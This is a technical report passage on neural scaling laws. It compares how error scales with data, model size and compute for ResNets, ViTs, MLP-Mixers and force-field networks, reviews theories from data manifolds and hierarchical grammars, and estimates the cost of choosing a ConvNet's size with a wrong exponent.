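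Hestness and colleagues concluded in 2017 that switching architectures shifts the learning curve without changing its exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues much the same for language models. The evidence from images is less clear, largely because exponents are hard to measure.

### Constants and exponents

The table shows the errors of three invented networks with no irreducible loss. Error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.30 for A and B and 0.35 for C.

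| Images seen | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20.0% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| 10 million | 10.0% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| 100 million | 5.0% | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.2% |

A and B differ only in the constant, so B needs twice as many images as A to reach any given error. C has the same error as B at 1 million images but overtakes A at 64 million. To match A's error at 1 billion images, C needs only about two thirds as many. Someone who compared the networks at 1 million images would therefore choose the wrong one for a large dataset.

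The gap between A and B shrinks from 4.6 percentage points to 0.6 even though their exponents are equal, so a narrowing gap is not evidence of different exponents. In the brain-similarity studies, Gokce and colleagues found that differences between model families shrank with more pre-training. Those families could have different exponents, have equal exponents, or be approaching the same ceiling.

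B and C have different exponents but never differ by more than about 1.3 points. Telling them apart would take precise measurements over a wide range of dataset sizes.

### Three families on JFT-300M

*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) has the broadest comparison of learning curves at scale. It covers two networks from each of three families, all pre-trained on JFT-300M: BiT (the modified ResNets from the early ViT comparisons), ViT, and MLP-Mixer, which splits images into patches like ViT but combines them with small fully connected networks instead of attention.

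The researchers then measured few-shot error on ImageNet, CIFAR-100, Caltech101 and a set of bird photographs, with 5, 10 or 25 labelled images per class. Six networks, four datasets and three numbers of labels gave 72 learning curves, each plotting error against the number of images seen in pre-training, counting repeats. Repeated images worked as well as new ones until the network began to overfit, which happened when it trained for a long time on a subset of 12 million images. The curves stop before that point, so their exponents describe the effect of longer training without overfitting, rather than the effect of more distinct images.

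To test a formula, they fitted it to the part of each curve up to half the largest number of images, then predicted the rest. The formula that worked best, rewritten in this report's symbols, was

(L − E)/(L₀ − L)^a = B/D^β

L₀ is the error of random guessing, and a is an extra constant that lets the curve flatten at small D, where the network has barely begun to learn. With a = 0, the formula is the ordinary power law with a floor. With a = 1, it has the same shape as the law Bryant and Liu later fitted to small ResNets. The table gives the typical relative error in predicting 10-shot ImageNet error.

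| Network | Family | Parameters | Prediction error, a fitted | Prediction error, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT/50/1 | ResNet | 61 million | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| BiT/101/3 | ResNet | 494 million | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| ViT-S/16 | ViT | 32 million | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 110 million | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| MiX/B/16 | MLP-Mixer | 73 million | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| MiX/L/16 | MLP-Mixer | 226 million | 1.0% | 4.4% |

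The formula predicted the ResNets' errors at least as well as the ViTs', which is good evidence that the same form of law applies to ResNets. However, the test covers only a doubling of the number of images, and other formulas can predict better. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that a more flexible formula, whose slope can change along the curve, gave the best predictions on 69% of the same 72 curves, compared with 14% for the next best formula.

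Within each family, the exponent relating few-shot error to images seen was larger for the larger network. This complicates comparisons between families because the larger BiT has 4.5 times as many parameters as the larger ViT, so a difference between their exponents could come from size as well as architecture. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues plot the exponents but don't list their values.

The pattern also conflicts with the additive law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which model size changes the level at which a learning curve flattens but not the exponent β. Either the additive law is wrong for few-shot error, or the fitted exponent is smaller only because the curve flattens earlier. The pattern did not hold for the same paper's language models, whose exponent was close to 1/3 and fell slightly as the models grew.

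### Many exponents for one curve

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also warn that a close fit does not establish the exponent. They fitted the ordinary law with a floor to the 10-shot ImageNet error of ViT-B/16, using results for up to 500 million images. Values of β from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted almost equally well. The best fit had β = 0.24, but β = 0.40 best predicted the error at 1 to 2 billion images.

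This is possible because a higher floor can offset a larger exponent. For example, two hypothetical curves could both pass through an error of 40% at 50 million images and 28% at 500 million, one with an exponent of 0.24 and a floor of 11.6%, and the other with an exponent of 0.40 and a floor of 20%. Between those two points, the curves differ by at most about half a percentage point. At 5 billion images, they predict errors of 21% and 23%.

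With β = 0.24, a tenfold increase in images removes 42% of the reducible error, and with β = 0.40 it removes 60%. The value of β also changes how best to split compute (C) between model size and data. If the exponent between error and model size is 0.35, the best model size grows as C^0.41 with β = 0.24 and as C^0.53 with β = 0.40. One ViT curve is therefore compatible with both the published ViT rule of C^0.4 and the NFNet rule of C^0.5. If a ResNet paper reported β = 0.30 and a ViT paper reported β = 0.35, the difference would be well within this uncertainty.

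The SoViT study adds to the doubt. It fitted an exponent of 0.65 to the same kind of relationship, namely how the 10-shot error of a fixed ViT falls as it trains on more images. Its networks were mostly larger, which may explain part of the difference, but it also used a different formula and range of training lengths.

More recent work on fitting methods supports the warning. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that several sets of constants can fit the data equally well. The optimizer then determines which set researchers report. Leaving the error floor out of the fit makes the exponent easier to determine but biases it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the resulting estimate can easily be less than half the true exponent.

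*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) repeated the whole fitting procedure on independent samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted laws agreed near the data and extrapolated well over one order of magnitude. Further out, the predictions depended on the irreducible error, and estimates of that varied widely from sample to sample. Extrapolating ResNet and ViT curves far beyond the data can therefore amount to comparing two unreliable estimates of irreducible error. It is safer to compare the architectures near sizes that people have already trained.

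One way to avoid the problem is to fix the exponents and compare only the constants. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) does this for language models, with 35 measurements per architecture. When all five parameters were fitted, the confidence intervals were too wide for a useful comparison. With the exponents fixed, the data constant B was 83.7 for a hybrid architecture (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for a transformer (88.7 to 102.0). If β were 0.35, the transformer would need about 1.4 times as much text to make up the difference. The same method would work for a ResNet and a ViT, but it assumes their exponents are equal, so it can't test whether they are.

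### Images with a known floor

If researchers know the loss floor in advance, the fit can't adjust it to compensate for a different exponent. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) were able to calculate the floor because they generated the images. For each class of a dataset, they trained a normalizing flow, a generative network that assigns an exact probability to every image. They used these probabilities to calculate the chance that a given image belongs to each class, and from that the lowest loss any classifier could reach. Subtracting this floor from a network's actual loss gives its excess loss.

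The main dataset imitates about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The lowest possible cross-entropy loss on it was 0.012 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), and the best possible classifier would be right 99.77% of the time. The table gives two networks' excess loss above that minimum.

| Network | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
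|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The ResNet's excess loss fell about sixfold, while the ViT's barely changed. Fitting a straight line to excess loss against data on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of about 0.3 for the ResNet and 0.03 for the ViT. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that, without pre-training, ViTs stall on small datasets.

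However, the exponents that they fitted for a wider set of networks tell a different story:

| Network | Type | Exponent, animal images | Exponent, ImageNet at 64×64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ConvNet | 0.039 ± 0.007 | 0.019 ± 0.006 |
| ConvNeXt | ConvNet | 0.030 ± 0.008 | 0.003 ± 0.003 |
| MobileNetV3 | ConvNet | 0.135 ± 0.025 | rises and falls |
| ViT-Base | transformer | 0.032 ± 0.010 | 0.018 ± 0.004 |
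| Swin | transformer | 0.030 ± 0.005 | 0.027 ± 0.010 |

On both datasets, the exponents of ResNet-50 and ViT-Base are the same within their uncertainty. ResNet-50's exponent of 0.039 means that a hundred times as many images would cut its excess loss by only 16%, so it benefits almost as little from more data as the ViT does. Only ResNet-18 therefore shows a contrast between ResNets and ViTs, with an exponent about eight times that of ResNet-50. The paper doesn't explain why the two ResNets differ so much.

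Pre-training is one possible explanation. With only 100 training images, the five networks classified 92% to 96% of images correctly, which is surprisingly high for networks that start from random weights. The researchers used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet in a separate experiment on shifts in the data. If some of the scaling runs also started from pre-trained weights, their exponents describe fine-tuning and aren't comparable with those of networks trained from scratch.

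The ImageNet exponents are also less reliable because the runs used at most 45,000 images in 1,000 classes, or 45 per class. Hestness and colleagues found that ResNets did no better than guessing below about 25 images per class, so much of this range probably comes before the power law begins. The researchers behind these runs also acknowledge that their default training settings may suit some architectures better than others. The method is an advance in measuring exponents, but these first results can't settle whether ResNets and ViTs have different exponents.

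### Regression on simulated images

Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, compared how well fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and a small ViT could estimate numerical quantities from images. The images were simulated magnetic patterns in a material made of two slightly twisted layers, and the networks had to estimate three quantities that produced each pattern: the twist angle, the strength of the magnetic coupling, and the anisotropy (how strongly the magnetism tends to point in one direction). The correct answers are known exactly because they were set in the simulation.

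The researchers trained the networks on 224 to 114,688 images and averaged about 20 runs for each ResNet and fully connected network and about 10 for each ViT. In all three architectures, the mean squared error fell as a power law in the number of images. The exponents ranged from about 1 to 2, far above those for image classification. Part of the difference is due to the metric, because squaring an error doubles its exponent. The typical error fell with an exponent of about 0.5 to 1.

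For the fully connected networks, the exponent between squared error and data depended on both the size of the network and the quantity it had to estimate:

| Quantity estimated | Exponent across network sizes |
|---|---|
| Twist angle | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Magnetic coupling | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Anisotropy | 1.2 to 1.8 |

Larger networks generally had larger exponents, as in the JFT-300M study. The exponents for ResNet-18 and the ViT, which the paper only plots, did not follow this trend. The fully connected networks tended to have the largest exponents of the three architectures, although they have the weakest inductive bias, with no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A stronger inductive bias therefore does not guarantee that error falls faster with more data.

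This study can't isolate the effect of architecture either, because ResNet-18 had about 50 times as many parameters as the ViT (11.2 million versus 0.23 million) and model size affects the exponent in this setting. The power law also broke down above roughly 29,000 images, partly because the twist angle estimates reached the limits of the computer's numerical precision.

Small choices in design and training also changed the results. Replacing the activation function (the simple nonlinear step between layers) changed the exponent by up to 28% for the anisotropy, but by no more than 3% for the magnetic coupling. When large networks were trained with a fixed learning rate, their errors were erratic and did not follow a power law over much of the range. Gradually lowering the learning rate restored the power law. A difference of 20% or 30% between the exponents of a ResNet and a ViT could therefore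 come from details unrelated to convolution or attention.

### Differences among convolutional networks

Comparing ConvNets with ViTs also assumes that ConvNets resemble one another. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) used CIFAR-100 to compare a plain network with eight convolutional layers to MobileNetV2, a residual design for phones that relies on depthwise convolutions. They varied only the width, which gave 18 networks with 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters, and trained each five times with the same recipe.

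These runs measure how fast error falls with model size, not with data. The exponent was 0.156 ± 0.002 for the plain network and 0.106 ± 0.001 for MobileNetV2. Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore cuts the error rate by 30% in the plain network and 22% in MobileNetV2.

However, the two fits cover different sizes, with up to 4.7 million parameters for the plain networks and 0.2 to 19.8 million for the MobileNets. In both families, extra parameters helped less as the networks grew. The exponent between neighbouring sizes fell from 0.23 to 0.10 for the plain network, and reached 0.006 for the largest MobileNets. Refitting the published accuracies over the range both families cover, about 0.2 to 5 million parameters, gives an exponent of roughly 0.12 for the plain network and 0.14 for MobileNetV2. This reverses the order of the two exponents, so the 47% difference comes largely from the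 choice of sizes.

The difference in their constants is more robust. At around 2.5 million parameters, the plain network reached 73.8% accuracy and MobileNetV2 reached 67.0%. MobileNetV2 needs fewer operations per parameter, but the plain network was also more accurate at equal compute. It reached 66.5% with 27 million multiply-adds per image, while a MobileNetV2 with 40 million reached 63.2%. Two ConvNets can therefore differ by more than ResNets and ViTs of similar size often do, so a constant measured on one ConvNet should not be used for another.

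The exponents also depend on the metric, so one fitted to loss can't be compared directly with one fitted to error rate. When Alnemari and colleagues fitted the training loss instead of the test error rate, the exponents rose to 0.84 and 0.30. Most of the increase probably reflects overfitting, since the largest plain network had almost no training loss but still misclassified about a quarter of the test images.

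In the brain-similarity study by Gokce and Schrimpf, ConvNeXt responded to more data more like a ViT than like a ResNet. ResNets and EfficientNets improved steadily from the smallest datasets onwards, while ConvNeXts and ViTs needed more data before their scores began to rise. The researchers added an extra constant to the scaling law for ConvNeXts and ViTs to describe this slow start. They attribute the difference to inductive bias, although ConvNeXt is also a convolutional network.

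The training recipes divide the networks in the same way. Gokce and Schrimpf trained ConvNeXts and ViTs with their original designers' recipes, and all the other networks with a simple recipe that used stochastic gradient descent and light augmentation. The slow start could therefore come from the recipe. The training objective also mattered. A small ViT needed far more steps to reach a given score when it learned from labels than when it used self-supervised methods, while ResNet-50 progressed at a similar rate with either.

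### How large the difference could be

Architecture can change the exponent in some fields. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compares four networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some have a built-in symmetry, so that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces in the same way. The exponent relating loss to model size ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, and the networks with built-in symmetry also had larger exponents relating loss to data. The fitted floor was close to zero for every architecture, which makes these exponents easier to compare than those for images. Convolution also has a built-in symmetry, since it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, but no image study has found such a large and consistent effect.

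In the 2020 runs on JFT-300M, ResNets needed about twice the compute of ViTs to reach the same ImageNet accuracy. Over the 28-fold range of ViT compute, that ratio rose from 1.8 to between 2.0 and 2.3, or by 11% to 28%. It would have risen by about 40% if the ViTs' exponent relating reducible error to compute had been 10% larger than the ResNets'. As a rough limit, the exponents probably differ by less than 10%, assuming that both families have the same error floor.

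This limit applies to the exponent relating error to compute, and most of the added compute in those runs went into larger networks. The exponent relating error to data could differ more between the two architectures. A direct test would need a ResNet and a ViT of similar size, trained on the same images with a recipe tuned for each, and a metric whose lowest achievable value is known.

The case for a difference between the architectures is stronger on small datasets without pre-training, where ViTs often need more data than ResNets before they start to improve. A ViT's error curve from a few thousand images is therefore a poor guide to a ResNet's.

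## Why scaling exponents might or might not depend on architecture

Measurements haven't settled whether ResNets and ViTs have the same scaling exponents, and two theories suggest different answers. In one, the data determine how fast error falls with scale, and architecture mainly changes the constant factor. The other predicts that a ConvNet can have twice the exponent of a transformer on data built from nested parts.

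### The data-manifold argument

A 224×224 colour image is a list of about 150,000 numbers, but a classifier needs far fewer to tell a cat from a dog. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) supposes that a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold, a surface on which d numbers are enough to locate any image. The number d is the manifold's intrinsic dimension.

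In their account, a larger network divides this surface into smaller regions and gives a separate answer in each. Regions with sides of length r number about r^(−d), and a network with N parameters can adjust about N of them independently, so r shrinks as N^(−1/d). Networks with the common ReLU activation compute a linear function within each region. If the correct answer varies smoothly, a linear function misses it by an amount proportional to r², so the squared error is proportional to r⁴. The same holds for cross-entropy above its floor, which gives

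L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

With d = 8, for example, the exponent is 0.5. Halving the side length of each region requires 2^8 = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to dataset size. As the number of training images D grows, the typical distance from a new image to the nearest training image shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that is right on every training image and varies smoothly must also be nearly right on images close to them. They proved that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d), and argued that it typically falls as about D^(−4/d).

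The argument has several conditions:

- Training and test images are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The correct answer and the network's output both vary smoothly over the surface.
- The network fits all its training images, and the labels contain no noise.
- Only one resource is scarce, so a study of data needs a network that is effectively unlimited in size.

The exponent changes when a small network has far more training images than parameters. Bahri and colleagues showed that the network's loss then approaches its limit with a data exponent of 1, because the remaining error comes from chance differences between training sets. They measured this value in fully connected and convolutional networks. Very small networks with different architectures could therefore have the same exponent for a reason that doesn't apply to a full-sized ResNet.

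Architecture can still affect the exponent through d, the dimension of the surface on which a network represents its data. Sharma and Kaplan expected different architectures to find surfaces of similar dimension for the same task, but they allowed for exceptions and predicted that the best architectures would have the smallest d. Under their theory, a ResNet and a ViT would share an exponent if they represented images on surfaces of the same dimension.

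### Tests of the manifold argument

Sharma and Kaplan measured d from the values in a network's last hidden layer. For each input, they compared the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first for a fraction μ^(−d) of inputs, so a high dimension makes the two distances nearly equal. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates higher ones.

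The relation α ≈ 4/d held closely when small fully connected networks learned to imitate another network with a known number of inputs. It also held for a small ConvNet on CIFAR-10. Other researchers, using more powerful networks on CIFAR-10, had found a larger exponent of about 0.5 and a smaller dimension of about 8, which also fits the relation. Sharma and Kaplan caution that the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that two networks can have different exponents on the same images without contradicting the theory.

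The evidence is weaker for larger networks. For GPT-2, the published exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension d of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. The theory allows this, because the exponent can exceed 4/d when the task has special structure. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that skip connections and attention may also inflate the measurement by superimposing several surfaces. ResNets and ViTs both have skip connections, so measuring d in the two architectures might not settle the question. Bahri and colleagues found the relation between d and the exponent "less clear" for ConvNets on standard image datasets, including Wide ResNets, which have more filters per layer than ordinary ResNets.

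Bahri and colleagues also changed the data and the network separately to see which affected the exponent relating test loss to the number of distinct images. All runs had the same number of training steps, equal to 200 epochs on the full dataset, so runs on smaller subsets repeated their images more often.

| Change | Dataset | Effect on the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the 100 classes into fewer, broader ones | CIFAR-100 | none visible |
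| Adding random noise to the pixels | CIFAR-10 | strong |
| Changing depth from 10 to 40 layers | CIFAR-10 | mild |
| Changing width from 1 to 12 times the base width | CIFAR-10 | exponent rises up to a certain width, then stays the same |

Merging classes changed the level of the loss but not the slope. Bahri and colleagues infer that the networks mostly learn the structure of the images, whatever the labels. This can't be true of every task, because in Čadež and Kim's magnetic images the exponent depended on which quantity the networks had to estimate. Broad and narrow categories of objects probably require similar features, while estimating different magnetic quantities may require different ones.

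The effect of width is consistent with the condition that data should be the only limit on performance. A narrow network runs out of capacity as the dataset grows, which flattens its scaling curve and lowers the fitted exponent. Once the network is wide enough, widening it further doesn't change the exponent. A small ResNet and a large ViT could therefore have different fitted exponents even if both architectures would have the same exponent when wide enough.

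These tests support the claim that the images affect the exponent, but they provide little evidence on whether attention and convolution have different exponents, because every network tested was a ResNet. They also show that an exponent measured on clean CIFAR images poorly predicts the exponent on noisy web photographs, even for the same ResNet.

In the ViT shape study, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also cite the manifold argument as a reason to expect the exponent c, which relates error to training length, to be the same whichever shape dimension they vary. They assume only that c is proportional to 1/d, not that it equals 4/d. If it did equal 4/d, their fitted value of 0.65 would imply about six dimensions for Google's 3 billion photographs, fewer than the eight reported for CIFAR-10. That is hard to believe, so the exact relation probably doesn't apply to 10-shot error. If the weaker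 claim is right and a ResNet compresses images as well as a ViT does, c should be the same for ResNets. The exponents for the benefit and drawback of increasing each shape dimension would still need measuring.

### Hierarchical data

In the manifold argument, the correct answer is a generic smooth function. Real images have more structure, since edges form eyes, eyes form faces, and the same edge can appear anywhere. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified version of this structure called the Random Hierarchy Model. The model generates a sequence from one hidden symbol by repeatedly replacing each symbol with a short string, using rules that are drawn at random and then fixed.

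Here is part of a small grammar with three symbols at each level and two rules per symbol:

- P becomes QR or RQ.
- Q becomes ab or ca.
- R becomes bb or ac.

The grammar can expand P into QR and then into abac, or into caac if it uses the other rule for Q. The pairs ab and ca are interchangeable because both stand for Q. No pair stands for two different symbols, so anyone who knew the rules could work backwards from the letters to P. The network gets only the letters and has to predict the last one from the rest.

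A network can learn that ab and ca are interchangeable because the same last letters tend to occur with both. The correlation between a pair and the last letter weakens with every link that separates them in the tree, and in a small training set, chance variation hides weak correlations. The network therefore learns the grammar one level at a time, starting with the pairs closest to the last letter in the tree.

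A ConvNet can do this with fewer examples because the same rules apply everywhere in the sequence. Once its filter has learned from a nearby pair that ab and ca both mean Q, it recognizes Q at every position. The network can then relate the last letter directly to hidden symbols such as Q. These symbols correlate with the last letter more strongly than the other letters do, because they are closer to it in the tree. The transformers in the study learned at the rate expected of a network that must decode each distant group from the weaker correlations between letters.

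If each symbol has m rules, the number of training sequences needed to uncover ℓ levels is proportional to

transformer: m^(2ℓ+1)

ConvNet: m^(ℓ+2)

One more level thus takes m² times as many sequences for the transformer but only m times as many for the ConvNet. Each level multiplies the excess loss by f, the fraction of possible strings that the rules use. Combining the two gives the exponents between excess loss and data:

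transformer: log(1/f)/(2 log m)

ConvNet: log(1/f)/log m

The ConvNet's exponent is exactly double. One of the grammars in the study had 16 symbols per level, four rules per symbol and four levels, with every symbol becoming a pair. Then f = 1/4, and the exponents are 0.5 and 1. The paper's formulas give these rough minimum numbers of training sequences:

| Levels uncovered | Transformer | ConvNet |
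|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

The training curves of both architectures followed the predicted slopes for several grammars. The researchers drew the predictions over the curves instead of fitting exponents, so the agreement is approximate, but a factor-of-two difference in slope is easy to see. They had trained the ConvNets with plain stochastic gradient descent and the transformers with Adam, so they also checked whether the optimizer was responsible. A transformer trained with plain gradient descent learned more slowly by a constant factor, but with the same slope.

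To find out which feature of the ConvNet mattered, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a locally connected network, which has the same connections as the ConvNet but separate weights at each position. Its loss fell in stages, as the ConvNet's did. The first two stages, which correspond to uncovering the first level of hidden symbols, came at about the same time in both networks, but the locally connected network took longer to reach the later ones. Its later progress matched the transformer's once the number of training steps was rescaled by a constant. In this setting, sharing weights across positions raised the exponent, while local connections without sharing only reduced the number of training steps needed for later progress by a constant factor.

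### From synthetic sequences to photographs

The experiment was close to ideal for a ConvNet. The network's filters divided the input into non-overlapping pairs of symbols, so each layer matched one level of the grammar. Objects in photographs vary in size, overlap and can start at any pixel, so a ResNet's overlapping 3×3 filters can't line up with all their parts. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention might do better on data whose trees vary in shape, or where the meaning of a part depends on its context.

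The transformer was also simpler than a ViT because it had attention layers but no MLPs. A ViT first applies the same learned matrix to every patch, much like a ConvNet with large, non-overlapping filters, so it may already have some of the ConvNet's advantage on small details.

In the 2020 runs on JFT-300M, ResNets needed about twice the compute to match ViTs throughout. If the predicted doubling of the data exponent applied in full to photographs, ResNets should have gained rapidly on ViTs. Those runs mostly varied model size, so they don't rule out a smaller difference in the exponent.

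A follow-up on real text also points towards a shared exponent. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponent of language models from how fast correlations between words weaken with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next word falls as the context gets longer. They predicted exponents of 0.185 for a set of children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, both consistent with the training curves of GPT-2-style transformers. They suggest that many deep architectures, possibly including ConvNets, share these exponents and differ only in their constants, and that the ConvNet's advantage on synthetic data may not hold for natural language. They didn't train ConvNets to check, and the theory has no counterpart for images yet.

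The two theories are partly compatible, because the manifold argument gives only a minimum rate of improvement for smooth tasks. A network can improve faster if it can exploit special structure in the task. Sharma and Kaplan demonstrated this with a target that was the sum of one function of three inputs and another of six. The exponent matched that of a six-dimensional problem rather than a nine-dimensional one, because the network could learn the two functions separately. A ConvNet could likewise beat the minimum rate on images if their structure suits shared filters.

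### Built-in symmetry in force fields

The best evidence on whether a built-in symmetry, such as convolution's, can change an exponent comes from *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, which compares networks that predict the forces between atoms but differ in how they treat the rotation of a molecule. The researchers trained the networks on up to 34 million molecules, using each one once, and enlarged them by adding width at a fixed depth. The last column of the table follows from the size and data exponents.

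| Network | Treatment of rotation | Error and size | Error and data | Error and compute | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | learned from data | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 | C^0.53 |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | C^0.50 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 | C^0.49 |
| eSEN | more detailed directional features that rotate with the molecule | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 | C^0.48 |

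Ten times the compute cuts the error by 28% in the unconstrained network and by 60% in eSEN. The ranking was the same with compute measured in GPU-hours, even though the symmetric networks use the hardware less efficiently.

Symmetry alone doesn't explain the full range of exponents. EGNN and eSEN both build in rotational symmetry, yet eSEN's data exponent is nearly twice as large. Adding symmetry in its simplest form, by moving from the unconstrained network to EGNN, gives a much smaller gain, from 0.31 to 0.39. Making eSEN's directional features more detailed also raised its compute exponent. The networks differ in more than symmetry, too, since GemNet-OC considers four atoms at a time and the others consider two.

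Teaching a network symmetry during training did not have the same effect as building it in. Adding a penalty for wrong predictions on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule raised the data exponent slightly and lowered the size exponent, which left the compute exponent unchanged. The extra copies also made training take about six times as much compute. Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over rotated copies at test time improved only the constant. By analogy, random crops might teach a ViT to ignore shifts without giving it the exponent of a network that has the symmetry built in.

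These differences are too large for the simple manifold argument to explain. The molecules average about 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, and accounting for rotation removes only three. An exponent proportional to 1/d would rise by about 4%, although the true dimension of the data may be lower than 81.

So architecture can change an exponent, but it's unclear how far this applies to images. Rotation is an exact symmetry of molecules, but shifting a photograph can move objects out of the frame. Shift symmetry in a ResNet is also only approximate, because the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. The study also left out standard transformers, which were unstable on this task. Its result is disputed even for molecules and similar geometric problems. An earlier study by Johann Brehmer and colleagues found that, with enough compute and data augmentation, networks without built-in symmetry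 could match those with it.

### The predicted split between size and data

Even if ResNets and ViTs have different exponents, the same split of compute between model size and data could be best for both, because in the standard law the best split depends only on the ratio of the data exponent to the size exponent. Doubling both exponents makes error fall faster but leaves the split unchanged. The force-field networks' exponents differ almost threefold, yet their best model size still grows roughly as C^0.5.

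The manifold argument also implies that the optimal parameter count grows as C^0.5, because the size and data exponents are both about 4/d. A ResNet and a ViT with different values of d would still divide compute between model size and data in the same way, provided that compute per image is proportional to parameter count. For a family that grows like EfficientNet, equal exponents imply about C^0.36 instead.

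Equal exponents are an idealization, though. Bahri and colleagues derived the equality for simplified linear models, and Sharma and Kaplan note that published data exponents are usually slightly larger than size exponents. Čadež and Kim found a much larger gap in fully connected networks estimating magnetic anisotropy, with size exponents of 0.18 to 0.43 and data exponents of 1.2 to 1.8. When the data exponent is larger, the optimal model size grows faster than C^0.5. The ViT rule of C^0.4 would instead require a size exponent 1.5 times the data exponent, which neither theory explains.

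*Neural Scaling Universality* reaches C^0.5 for language models in another way. It derives a data exponent of 1/3 from the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and a size exponent of 1/3 from the effects of width and depth. Image classifiers also end in a softmax, but their exponents vary so much between datasets that it isn't safe to assume a fixed value of 1/3.

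The hierarchical theory doesn't predict how best to split compute between model size and data, because Cagnetta and colleagues made their networks wide enough that size no longer mattered. If weight sharing doubled only the data exponent, the best split would change. Suppose a transformer's size and data exponents are both 0.35, so its best size grows as C^0.5, where C is compute. A ConvNet with exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.70 for data would have a best size that grows as C^0.67. With ten times the compute, the ConvNet would need 4.6 times the parameters, compared with 3.2 times for the transformer. The NFNet runs gave roughly C^0.5, which is evidence against such a large shift, but they were too coarse to exclude a smaller one.

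## Choosing the size of a convolutional network in practice

Someone who has a good small ResNet and a much larger budget for the next network can borrow a growth rule or measure their own. Borrowing a rule requires no new experiments but may give the wrong size. The two-variable law gives a rough estimate of how much a wrong size hurts performance.

### The cost of a wrong exponent

Suppose that error falls with model size and with data at the same rate, α = β = 0.35, that compute is proportional to ND, and that every training image is new. At the compute-optimal size, the penalties for finite size and finite data are then equal, and each makes up half of the reducible loss R. A network that is r times too small sees r times as many images for the same compute. Its size penalty grows by a factor of r^0.35 and its data penalty shrinks by the same factor, so the new reducible loss is

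R′ = (R/2)·(r^0.35 + r^(−0.35))

A network that is r times too large has the same loss. If compute grows by a factor g and someone uses C^0.4 where C^0.5 is right, r = g^(0.5 − 0.4). For a 100-fold increase,

r = 100^0.1 = 1.58

R′/R = (1.175 + 0.851)/2 = 1.013

The reducible loss is 1.3% higher than it needs to be. This loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.175) along the optimal path, so making up the difference takes 1.013^(1/0.175) = 1.08 times the compute. The table repeats the calculation for other cases in which C^0.5 is the correct scaling.

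| Rule used | Growth in compute | Model too small by | Rise in reducible loss | Extra compute to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C^0.4 | 10 times | 1.3 times | 0.3% | 2% |
| C^0.4 | 100 times | 1.6 times | 1.3% | 8% |
| C^0.4 | 10,000 times | 2.5 times | 5.2% | 34% |
| C^0.3 | 100 times | 2.5 times | 5.2% | 34% |
| C^0.3 | 10,000 times | 6.3 times | 21.5% | about 200% |

All of this assumes that the small network was the ideal size. If it was half its ideal size, using C^0.4 over a 100-fold increase in compute makes the large network 3.2 times too small. Its reducible loss is then 8.3% higher than at the ideal size, nearly twice the sum of the increases from the starting size alone (3.0%) and the exponent alone (1.3%). If the small network was twice its ideal size, the two errors mostly cancel.

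A scaling exponent borrowed from ViTs describes how the best model size grows with compute, but doesn't give the size to start from. A ViT's best size at a small budget doesn't indicate a ResNet's, so one should measure at least one IsoFLOP curve for the ConvNet, at a budget small enough to allow several training runs.

### Whether a refit pays

A full refit needs several such curves. For example, one could train seven network sizes at each of four budgets (1/3,000, 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100 of the final run's compute). These 28 runs use about 10% of the final run's compute. Trying two learning rates for each raises that to 20%, and three test runs at 1/30 of the final budget add another 10%, for a total of about 30%. Under the assumptions above, a network has to be about 2.4 times too large or too small to waste that much compute.

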